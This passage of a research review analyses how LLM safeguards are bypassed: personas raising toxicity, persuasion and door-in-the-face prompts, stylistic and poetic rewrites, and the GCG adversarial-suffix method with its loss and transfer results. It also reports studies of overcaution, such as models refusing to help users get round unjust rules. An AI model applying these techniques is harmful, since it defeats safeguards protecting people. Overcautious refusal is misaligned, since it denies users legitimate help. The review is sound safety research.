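The average increases for bare descriptions understate the effect of the seven unpleasant personas, because the category also includes "a good person" and "a normal person". The unpleasant personas raised toxicity most in all four models. "A normal person" raised it moderately, and "a good person" had almost no effect.

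The effect on refusals was much less consistent. Hostile descriptions made Qwen and Ernie refuse less often, but made DeepSeek and Hunyuan refuse more often. DeepSeek's answers nevertheless became far more toxic, so anyone monitoring only its refusal rate would have wrongly concluded that hostile personas made it safer.

Hunyuan refused most often overall. In a separate repeated-prompt test, it refused close to half of the requests on the first attempt. Liu and colleagues attribute its small ratios to its cautious safeguards. Its refusals cannot have lowered the scores directly, since the analysis excluded them, but the requests it did answer may have invited less hostility.

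The repeated-prompt test also shows that a model may answer a request it has already refused once. Over ten attempts, the refusal rate fell from about 7% to almost zero in DeepSeek, and from nearly 50% to a little over 30% in Hunyuan. The researchers interpret this as refusals weakening with repetition. But each attempt was a fresh request with no memory of the others, so the true rate per attempt should have stayed about the same. The reported rates more likely show the share of requests that the model had refused every time so far, which matches how the study counted refusals elsewhere.

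Two weaknesses in the measurements affect comparisons between the models. The classifier that detected refusals was trained only on Qwen's responses, so it may have missed refusals that other models phrased differently. Perspective API scored Chinese text, in which it may overlook culturally specific insults. Comparing one model's answers with and without a persona reduces these problems, but does not remove them if the persona changes the style of the text.

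### Who the toxic output is about

The target of a request can affect toxicity almost as much as the choice of public figure. In the experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, average toxicity across all personas ranged from 0.22 for remarks about races to 0.33 for remarks about sexual orientations. Differences within a category were sometimes larger, with remarks about Africans scoring 0.10 and remarks about Northern Europeans 0.29. Remarks about men and non-binary people were more toxic than remarks about women. When playing dictators, the model was harsher about countries in Europe and the Americas than about those in Africa and Asia, and especially harsh about former colonial powers.

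Some of this reverses the usual pattern of online abuse. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the people who rated the model's answers in training may have given uneven feedback about different groups. A model could then learn to be careful about groups the raters considered vulnerable, without learning to avoid abuse in general.

The Chinese models fit that explanation fairly well. Liu and colleagues found the most refusals for requests about sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity and religion, and few for age, education or social class. When they asked the models to speak as a nasty person, the highest toxicity scores were often for remarks about groups that a safety team might not think to protect. Scores reached 0.92 for younger sisters in DeepSeek, 0.72 for rural people in Qwen, 0.69 for sons in Hunyuan, and 0.60 for male classmates and people from Liaoning province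 in Ernie. A toxicity score does not distinguish a rude remark about younger sisters from racial abuse, although they are different kinds of harm.

Sexual orientation is an exception because it drew many refusals but also high scores when the models answered. In DeepSeek, the sexual orientation and physical appearance categories scored up to about 0.13 higher than the reference category, remarks about people from particular regions. Both studies therefore rank sexual orientation at or near the top. Perspective's known tendency to score harmless mentions of gay people as toxic could explain part of that ranking. This matters less when researchers compare the same target with and without a persona, since the identity term appears in both conditions.

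The gender of the persona had a smaller effect. Deshpande's male personas averaged a toxicity of 0.26 and the female ones 0.22, and the model responded slightly more often as a man (67% against 63%). In the sentence continuations, both scored 0.13. The researchers balanced politicians and journalists by sex but dictators only by era, so dictators may explain some of the gap if the comparison included them. Liu and colleagues tested whether persona gender affected refusal. Wherever the difference was significant, the models refused more often as a woman. This was the case for four of the six wordings in Qwen, three each in DeepSeek and Hunyuan, and one in Ernie. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models associate women with caution and empathy. Their result concerns refusals and does not establish that male personas give more toxic answers.

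A role can also introduce prejudice that a toxicity classifier would miss. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (2024) asked ten models the same questions with and without an assigned role, and found that roles can add socially biased answers.

### Are the models only echoing the prompt?

Giving a model the role of "a nasty person" also puts a hostile word into the prompt, and asking it to say something bad about a group adds another. Models tend to continue in the tone of the text they receive, so the persona experiments might partly measure imitation of the prompt.

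Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu provide the clearest evidence of imitation in their 2026 study of sentence openings, which used no personas. Mistral 7B Instruct had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.66 on toxic openings and 0.19 on non-toxic ones, and the instruction-trained Llama also scored much lower on non-toxic openings. The researchers read a selection of outputs that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity and judged that every one depended on the prompt. The kind of abuse often carried over too, with profanity in the prompt followed by profanity in the output. Because the selection included only highly toxic outputs, it can't be used to estimate how often imitation happens. The models were also small and fairly old.

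Several results are hard to explain by imitation alone. In Deshpande's second experiment, the sentence openings were the same in every condition, yet toxicity rose from 0.09 with no persona to 0.53 for the nasty person. Richard Nixon's name contains no insult, but it led to more than twice the toxicity of Nelson Mandela's given the same requests. Ernie's largest ratio came from a request for something good. Across the 52,002 everyday prompts that Zhang, Shen and colleagues examined, the correlation between prompt and response toxicity was only 0.335.

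The evidence therefore suggests that the role has a real effect, at least for named people, whose names can influence a model only through what it has learned about them. The effect is less certain for bare descriptions. These studies compare a persona with no persona, so they can't separate the effect of the hostile adjective from that of the role. A better control would mention a nasty person elsewhere in the system prompt, for instance as a neighbour, without telling the model to speak as that person. If toxicity rose just as much, the role itself would explain very little of the increase.

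Imitation matters in longer conversations too. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.ai, a service where users chat with characters, with nine simulated users acting out 25 scenarios. Of 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% contained a harmful response. Harm was most concentrated in replies that mirrored or reinforced what the user had said. Of these replies, 60.3% were harmful when the user had expressed a risky intention, and 56.1% when the user had been hostile. The study defined harm more broadly than toxicity. It also didn't test the chatbot without a character, so it cannot show how many of the harmful replies the role caused. The results suggest, though, that a companion character can do harm by agreeing with the user, without being rude.

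### Rude characters and characters without rules

The personas in the experiments by Deshpande and Liu specified how a model should sound. Jailbreak prompts such as DAN also give the model a character that supposedly has no rules, which combines a role with an instruction override. The two kinds of prompt may have different effects. A rude character mainly changes the tone of an answer, whereas a supposedly rule-free character is meant to get the model to give any answer it would otherwise withhold.

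Experiments often mix a role with instructions about tone. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried a publicly shared prompt that described an amoral chatbot without guidelines, and GPT-4 replied to a mundane prompt about financial advice with a stream of abuse. But the role prompt also told the chatbot to swear constantly and insult the user, so the model may simply have followed those instructions. The reply shows that such a role can produce toxic output, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 would also have explained how to make a weapon.

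The bare descriptions drew toxic output without claiming that the character was free of rules. Researchers could test what that claim adds by comparing a polite character and a rude one, each with and without it. They would need to measure toxicity and dangerous help separately. If the claim mattered only for dangerous help, a filter trained to spot it would do little about abusive personas.

Ordinary fictional characters can weaken refusals too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, none of them chosen to get around the models' rules. They asked the models unsafe questions and safe ones that look similar, such as how to "kill" a computer program. At the start of a conversation, the models were worse at telling the two apart in character than without a persona, answering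 more of the unsafe questions and refusing more of the safe ones.

Unsafe answers increased in every category examined except discrimination, the category closest to toxic output. Counting refusals also exaggerates the danger somewhat. When asked about sniping a politician, one small model playing the office manager Michael Scott answered as if the question were about criticising politicians. Its reply counts as an answer, although it would not help someone plan a killing.

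The persona's effect faded as the conversation went on. Luz de Araujo and colleagues inserted the test questions at ten points in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The persona gradually disappeared from the models' responses, and their refusal rates returned to normal. Using a persona also made less difference in larger models. Most toxicity experiments use a single request and response, so they measure the persona's effect when it is strongest.

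### Newer models

Safety training may also change how a model plays a hostile character. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 on 800 fictional characters, split equally among heroes, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model scored how faithful each performance was to the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 entries at playing villains, although it was among the highest-ranked models for general conversation.

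The models had particular trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and sometimes replaced them with open aggression. In one scene, two ancient rulers are supposed to scheme against each other, but the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering had them trade insults and threats. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than general hostility. They measured how faithfully the models played their characters, not toxicity, but a toxicity classifier would probably score insults and threats as more toxic than scheming. A model that plays villains badly could therefore appear more toxic than one that plays them well.

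A search of recent preprints found no test of persona-driven toxicity on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *PersonaHate* (November 2026), which compared direct requests for hate speech with requests that used a persona. It covered 100 personas and 34 identity groups, but its three commercial models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all several generations old or smaller than their developers' best. The difference between direct and persona requests was more than five times as large for GPT-4o mini as for Claude 3 Haiku. Because older models vary this much, the figures from 2023 are a poor basis for predicting how a current model would behave.

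## How much does the framing of a request change compliance?

In controlled experiments, instruction framing has raised compliance by anywhere from less than two to more than fifty percentage points, and some framings have lowered it. The effect depends at least as much on which requests the researchers chose as on the kind of framing.

Framings fall into four groups, according to which part of a request they change. A stated purpose or fictional setting adds a reason for asking, such as a lesson, a security audit or a novel, but is meant to leave the requested material the same. Social pressure, such as flattery or an expert's endorsement, changes the relationship between user and model but keeps both the purpose and the material. An instruction override only adds a statement about which rules apply. Style and tone change how the user asks, so a frightened, formal or rhyming version should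 still ask for the same thing. This is hard to achieve because changing the tone usually changes the words too.

### Persuasion with matched controls

The best evidence on social pressure comes from a 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They tested three smaller models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on so that each model worked through the request before answering. In every conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of Cialdini's seven principles, they wrote one prompt that used it and a matched control that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all.

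A judge model rated each response as no compliance (a refusal), partial compliance (naming chemicals but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures) or full compliance (a substantive procedure that included such details). *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the headline rates include both partial and full compliance, so they don't show how often a user would have received a complete procedure. People also rated a random sample of 70 conversations. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73, which is respectable but leaves room for error on individual responses.

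Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The table also includes the mild-insult results from the 2025 preliminary study, which used GPT-4o mini.

| Principle | Drug request, control | Drug request, persuasion | Gain (points) | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion |
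|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 19% | 100% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2% | 47% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 90% | 96% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 32% | 72% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 13% | 85% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 12% | 23% |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the total gain on drug requests. Without it, the average gain falls from 16 points to 12. The commitment comparison is also the least closely matched. In the published example, the control is the question alone, while the persuasive version first has the model answer an easier question about a related substance. The persuasive conversation is therefore longer and already contains relevant chemistry, and either could have contributed to the gain.

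The control rates range from 19% to 57%, although every control asked about the same six substances, so differences in the supposedly neutral wording changed compliance as much as the strongest persuasion principle did. If the published example is typical, the bare question succeeded 47% of the time. That is more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, reciprocity and unity, considerably more often than the flattery used for liking, and only about four points below the average for all seven principles. The 16-point gain therefore measures what a principle adds to an otherwise similar prompt, not the advantage of persuasion over a plain request.

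Framing can also have a much larger effect in particular cases than it does on average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one steroid request 6% of the time when a stranger was asking and 66% when the user's prompt attributed the request to a family member. The average gain for unity was 22 points. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the principles, because the size of each effect depends heavily on how they worded it.

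### Why these rates do not describe ordinary use

Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled. They grouped substances from US government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals by type and ran a pilot on every candidate. They then drew one substance per group from those with intermediate compliance rates.

This makes the experiment more sensitive, since persuasion cannot raise a rate that is already 100%, and a change is hard to detect when almost every response is a refusal. But it also makes a 35% compliance rate weak evidence of how these models handle drug questions in general, and weaker evidence of how they handle the requests their developers guard most closely.

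The odds of compliance give a rough idea of how much the choice of requests could matter. With *p* as the compliance rate, the odds are:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9, from 0.55 to 1.05. If the same factor applied to a request with a 1% compliance rate, persuasion would raise that rate to about 1.9%. The experiment excluded such requests, so it is unknown whether the factor holds for them.

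### Why the effect was larger in 2025

In the preliminary study, Meincke and colleagues held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, and persuasion raised compliance across the insult and drug requests from 33.4% to 72.1%. According to Dolan, the researchers then tried other insults and chemicals in 98,000 further conversations, and persuasion again raised compliance.

They say the effect was smaller in 2026 mainly because GPT-4o mini was a smaller model that did not reason before answering, and because the insult was an easier request. GPT-4o mini's compliance rates without persuasion cast doubt on the second reason.

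The newer models also sometimes identified the tactic. In the liking condition, one model's written reasoning described the user as trying to flatter it. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects persuasion, and that they therefore had to make the time pressure in their scarcity prompts less obvious. The nine-point gain for scarcity thus comes from a prompt adapted to newer models. A more obvious version might have had no effect or reduced compliance.

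The fall from 39 points to 16 does not measure progress in safety training alone, because the model, the requests and the prompts all changed between the two studies. It is still reasonable to conclude that simple persuasion worked less well on the newer models, since even the researchers' subtler prompts produced a smaller gain.

### Other kinds of social pressure

Before these experiments, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) had applied a wider list of human persuasion techniques to language models in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. Cialdini's seven principles don't include door-in-the-face, in which a person makes a large request, is refused and then asks for something smaller. Jordan (2026) tested this technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*.

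The requests were far milder than those in the drug experiment. Each of 60 questions asked for a single negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent. In the test condition, the user first demanded a complete ranking, presented as objective fact, and the model normally declined at least part of the request. The user then asked the smaller question in the same words as in the control condition, where it was the only message. Jordan repeated every condition ten times and counted a response as compliant only if two judge models agreed.

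| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The 2026 persuasion experiment tested the same three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every principle raised compliance. With the techniques tested here, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change, and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less. Results for one set of persuasion techniques therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even with the same models.

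Opus 5's first reply was a clear refusal in only 57.5% of conversations and otherwise often gave much of the ranking, which may explain some of the gain. When Jordan counted only conversations that began with a clear refusal, the gain was 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting. On requests that the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, the technique produced no significant gain for any model, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often.

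Jordan also tried opening with an ordinary factual question. This lowered compliance with the opinion question in all nine models, by about 18 points overall. If drug requests behave similarly, the large effect of commitment must come at least partly from the content of the earlier exchange, in which the model helped with something related, and not just from having had one.

Authority had a much smaller effect in a medical setting. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, gave 20 models multiple-choice decisions with two safe and two unsafe options, in about 10 million runs. They added pressures modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, including a superior's order, a threat and an assurance that someone else was responsible. Without a safety reminder in the prompt, the models chose an unsafe option 14.3% of the time under no added pressure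 and 16.0% of the time under a superior's order. (The paper gives the overall rate without a reminder as 16.6%, which is impossible if no single condition exceeded 16.0%, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.)

Omar and colleagues conclude that models consistently obey unsafe instructions from authority, and the effect is consistent, but most of the unsafe choices would have occurred without the order. In cases adapted from real hospital discharge notes, the rate of unsafe choices was 44.4% in the control and 48.6% with the order. Even the control versions of these cases included an instruction to skip recommended care, so added authority may have had little further effect. The models could also choose a safe option without refusing the task, so the result is hard to compare with compliance in an open conversation.

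### Overrides and stated purposes

Instruction overrides alone seem to increase compliance very little. Niloy and Rahaman found a pooled success rate of 8.0% for overrides and 7.7% for direct requests, compared with 53.4% for hypothetical framing.

Stating a purpose for a request has affected some recent models much more than others. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on safe and risky software security tasks. Adding a stated purpose changed little for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek. But the share of risky requests that GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused fell from 54.5% to 20.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful with safe requests. An average across these models would hide both changes.

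### Linguistic style

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, examined whether tone alone can change a response. They took 512 harmful requests from three datasets and produced versions in 11 styles, including polite, fearful, flattering and threatening. They made one set of versions by inserting the request into a fixed template for each style, and the other by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request. They tested 16 models at temperature zero and also used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

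The table shows a selection of results for 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that shares its name with the classifier.

| Model | Original wording | Fixed templates | GPT-4.1 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 23.5% | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

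The rise of 57.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B was the largest in the study. The smallest rise among the rewritten requests was for Grok 4 on another dataset, from 9.0% to 9.6%. Curious, fearful and compassionate styles generally worked best. On the HarmBench requests, they scored between 12% and 14% across all models, while passive-aggressive, scolding and threatening styles scored below 3%.

These style rates look unexpectedly low compared with the model rates, and the paper does not explain how it combined 11 styles into one figure per model. It attributes the largest rises to "at least one linguistic style" succeeding, which suggests that a request counted as a success if any of its styled versions worked. If so, each request had 11 chances to succeed when styled but only one in its original form, which could raise the styled rates even if tone made no difference.

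On Shen and colleagues' dataset of questions put to ChatGPT, the original wording succeeded 32% of the time on average across the 16 models, but no individual style is listed above 13%. Either every style made those requests less successful, or the two sets of figures use different denominators. The ranking of the styles is therefore more reliable than the reported size of the effect.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the styled requests in neutral language. Success rates fell, which they offer as further evidence that tone is responsible, but the fall is too large for tone alone to explain. On the questions from Shen and colleagues, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 49.4% with the original wording, 60.9% with the styled rewrites and 7.0% after neutralisation. Removing only the tone should have brought the rate back to about 49%. GPT-4.1 probably changed the content of some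 requests as well, and it may have done the same when it added the styles.

The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 400 responses, but all of those were responses to requests in their original wording. The check therefore doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable for emotional or flattering requests.

### Prose and verse

Verse is a more extreme change of style. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,197 prose requests from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons and 1,200 poetic versions written by another model. Three judge models assessed the responses and people checked them. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose requests and 46.9% of the poems.

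*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of a much larger group of models, reports increases in success rate ranging from single digits to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the model's provider. According to *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), that study covered 25 models and found success rates of 62% for handwritten poems and about 43% for automatic conversions. The handwritten poems were a separate set from the 1,200 conversions, so the difference does not show that people write more effective poems.

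It is unclear how much of this is due to poetry. The poems given to Qwen were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and the study had no prose control of the same length. Sorokoletova and colleagues added and removed individual features, such as rhyme or metre, in samples of 30 matched pairs. Changing a single feature changed the safety verdict only about 16% of the time. Adding rhyme made seven of the 30 prose requests succeed, but they attributed this to the word changes needed to make the lines rhyme. Verse may work largely because it departs from the vocabulary of a typical harmful request, and an equally long prose paraphrase could conceivably do the same.

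### When compliance is correct

An attack success rate counts compliance with a reframed request as a failure by the model. This is fair only if the user is still asking for the same thing, and a new framing can change how a reasonable person would understand the request. A novelist who needs a frightening laboratory scene does not need a working procedure. If the model writes the scene but leaves the chemistry vague, it has answered a different request from the one it would refuse, yet a judge that checks only for refusals will record a successful attack.

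Jordan provides strong evidence that models respond to such differences. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts. An explanation is often harmless when a set of instructions is not, so the rewrites did not trick the models. The experiment had no control that reworded the requests while still asking for usable material, so some of the change could come from rewording alone. The result still makes the curious style in Panda and Rai's experiment harder to interpret, because a rewrite that expresses a wish to understand something may well ask for an explanation where the original asked for instructions.

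The objection applies more to toxic output than to dangerous help. Whether an insult does harm depends on who receives it and whether they wanted it. OpenAI lets users ask for a roast, and in several versions of the preliminary persuasion study the user said that the insult was fine. GPT-4o mini's refusals in the control condition were arguably mistakes, which persuasion corrected. But a working procedure for making a drug is equally usable no matter who asks for it or why. The 2026 experiment is therefore better evidence of a safeguard failing, since a family connection or a compliment gives the model no good reason to supply the procedure.

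Software security falls between these cases. A proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, can help a defender test a repair or an attacker build a working exploit. The requester's purpose matters, but the model can't verify it. Experts also disagree about which requests are dangerous. Saebo and colleagues had three security researchers rate how far each proof of concept would take an attacker, and pairs of raters agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time. In the other 18% of comparisons, one of the two raters would have disagreed with the model whether it complied or refused.

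Models can also give too little weight to context. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond when users ask for help getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The researchers removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of these requests, although they discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases. Pattison and colleagues treat such refusals as errors of moral reasoning. That judgement assumes the user's account is true, but a dishonest user could describe a good rule in the same way.

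## What do adversarial suffixes do, and do they work on deployed models?

An adversarial suffix makes a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, and a model that begins this way usually continues. In 2023 researchers used suffixes to get past the safety training of several commercial chatbots. In later tests, suffixes alone have added little against closed models newer than GPT-3.5, although it is often hard to tell why an attempt failed.

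### What the search optimises

Refusals and agreements tend to diverge within the first few words, and each later token depends on those before it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore chose a target opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, then searched for a suffix that made this opening as probable as possible.

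Let *x* be the request (with the chat formatting around it), *s* the suffix, and *y*₁ to *y*ₕ the *h* tokens of the target opening. The search tries to make this loss small:

loss(*s*) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

*p*(…) is the probability the model assigns to token *t* of the opening, given the request, the suffix and the earlier tokens of the opening. The sum runs from *t* = 1 to *h*. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole opening. It is 0 if the model is certain to begin with this opening, and grows as the opening becomes less likely.

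Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole opening has a probability of 0.04, and the loss is 3.2, using natural logarithms. A suffix that raises only the first probability, to 0.6, increases the probability of the opening to 0.24 and cuts the loss to 1.4.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons why the loss covers only the opening of the answer, even though the attacker wants the rest. A request has many possible answers, and the model may be more likely to produce some of them than the one the attacker picks. A full target answer would also suit only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many. They had the opening restate the request because a suffix aimed only at a word of assent could succeed by changing the subject. They then added up the losses for 25 requests and for two or four models, and searched for one suffix that reduced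 the total.

They did target complete texts in a separate experiment, which is closer to toxic output. They tried to make a model produce exact harmful strings from a collection that included profanity and threats. They succeeded for 88 of 100 strings with Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, and for 57 with Llama 2 7B Chat. Because the attacker already has the text, the result mainly shows how precisely an input can control a model's output.

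The usual loss covers only the opening of the answer, so even after a successful search the model may agree and then write something useless. The refusal-phrase rule is an especially poor measure of suffixes because it checks for almost the same thing that the search optimises. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for suffixes directly on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small open model. The success rate was 93.3% under the rule but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the answers. When they modified the search, the success rate on a small Llama model rose from 68.7% to 73.6% under the rule but stayed about the same under GPT-4o.

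### Why the strings look like nonsense

The loss does not reward readability. The search can use any token in the vocabulary, including word fragments, punctuation and bits of code, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations would make sense to a reader. The string with the lowest loss is therefore likely to be gibberish. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that human testers would struggle to find such strings by hand. Gibberish is also easier to catch with a filter that looks for improbable text.

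A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible one-token change to the suffix, or about 500,000 changes for a ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 50,000. The estimates are imperfect because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing one token with another is a much larger one. Before 2023, searches of this kind often failed against models with safety training.

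An adversarial suffix gives the model no reason to treat a request differently, unlike a role-play or framing prompt, whose meaning a person can read. If the request was already harmful and the model complies, the safeguard has clearly failed.

### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues published their results in July 2023, after sharing preliminary findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. When they tested suffixes on the same model they had used to find them, suffixes made for many requests worked on 98% of new requests with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B Chat. More surprisingly, they reported that suffixes also transferred to closed models. To test this, they made two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open family, then tried them with 388 new requests.

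| Model | Request alone | Told in plain words to begin by agreeing | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 34.3% to 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% to 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 0% | 31.7% to 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 2.6% to 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% to 1.8% | 2.1% |

The plain-words column is a useful control. Openly asking GPT-3.5 to start by agreeing raised the success rate by about four percentage points, while a machine-found suffix raised it by more than thirty, so the suffixes did more than a readable request for the same opening.

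The last column is less impressive than it looks, because it gives the attacker up to four suffixes per request and counts any success. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight responses to each prompt. The several suffixes were partly redundant too. If the three for which GPT-4 results are listed had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. Even with a fourth, the measured figure was 46.9%, so they must often have succeeded on the same requests. (Elsewhere in the paper the GPT-4 figure is 53.6%, and the introduction mentions success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together.)

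Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more susceptible because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, the high rates may partly reflect the models' similarity, and a closed model with a different training history would be harder to attack this way. The result for Claude 2 is consistent with that, but the higher rates for Claude 1 and PaLM 2 show that similarity to ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation.

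### Later tests of transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. For each model, they measured how much a suffix raised the success rate over the request alone. Some suffixes transferred to models such as Guanaco 7B, but none did so consistently. Transfer was worst for models trained on human or AI preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The average increase was zero for Llama 2 7B Chat, a 7B Gemma model from Google and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

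These tests used the same requests as the search, which gave the attacker an advantage. But responses were limited to 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words, so the judge could have missed harmful material that would have come later. The researchers also reproduced the high transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They object to the belief that a suffix made on one model will generally work on another, not to the original measurements.

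They also found that a model's response to plain requests poorly predicts its response to suffixes. One model trained only on examples of good answers gave harmful answers to about 2% of plain requests, but models of this type were much easier to attack with suffixes than models trained on preferences.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined transfer on a larger scale, with 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. It measured transfer to new requests separately from transfer to new models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than suffixes made on Qwen2.5 3B worked on Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix for one would work on the other.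 Because the results are so irregular, testing a handful of suffixes on one pair of models gives a poor estimate of transfer in general.

Luo and Han (2026) provide the clearest comparison for closed models in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tried each of 100 harmful requests up to 15 times, with reasoning switched off, and counted a request as fulfilled if any try succeeded. In the suffix condition, they divided the 15 tries among five strings. Two were already public, and the researchers had made the other three using Vicuna or Llama 2.

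| Model | Request alone | Suffix | Suffix and written template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 22% | 40% | 100% |

The suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5, though repeating the request without a suffix was enough for more than half of the tasks. With the suffixes, GPT-4o fulfilled eight more requests out of 100 than without them, and Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled three fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence that the suffixes affected the two newer closed models.

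### Suffixes combined with written templates

The last column of the table shows a different method, which places the request inside a long written template and adds its own suffix. It reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2% for suffixes without a template. The template may account for most of the difference, but the comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include the template without a suffix, and the two methods used different suffixes.

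Xu and colleagues tested the same method, which they call LLM-Adaptive, on ten models in their Security Cube benchmark of May 2026. They later repeated the test with new requests to check whether newer models did well only because they had seen the benchmark's requests in training.

| Model | Weights | Original requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 97% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 91% | 94% |
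| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 95% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | 0% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 5% | 8% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 0% | Not listed |

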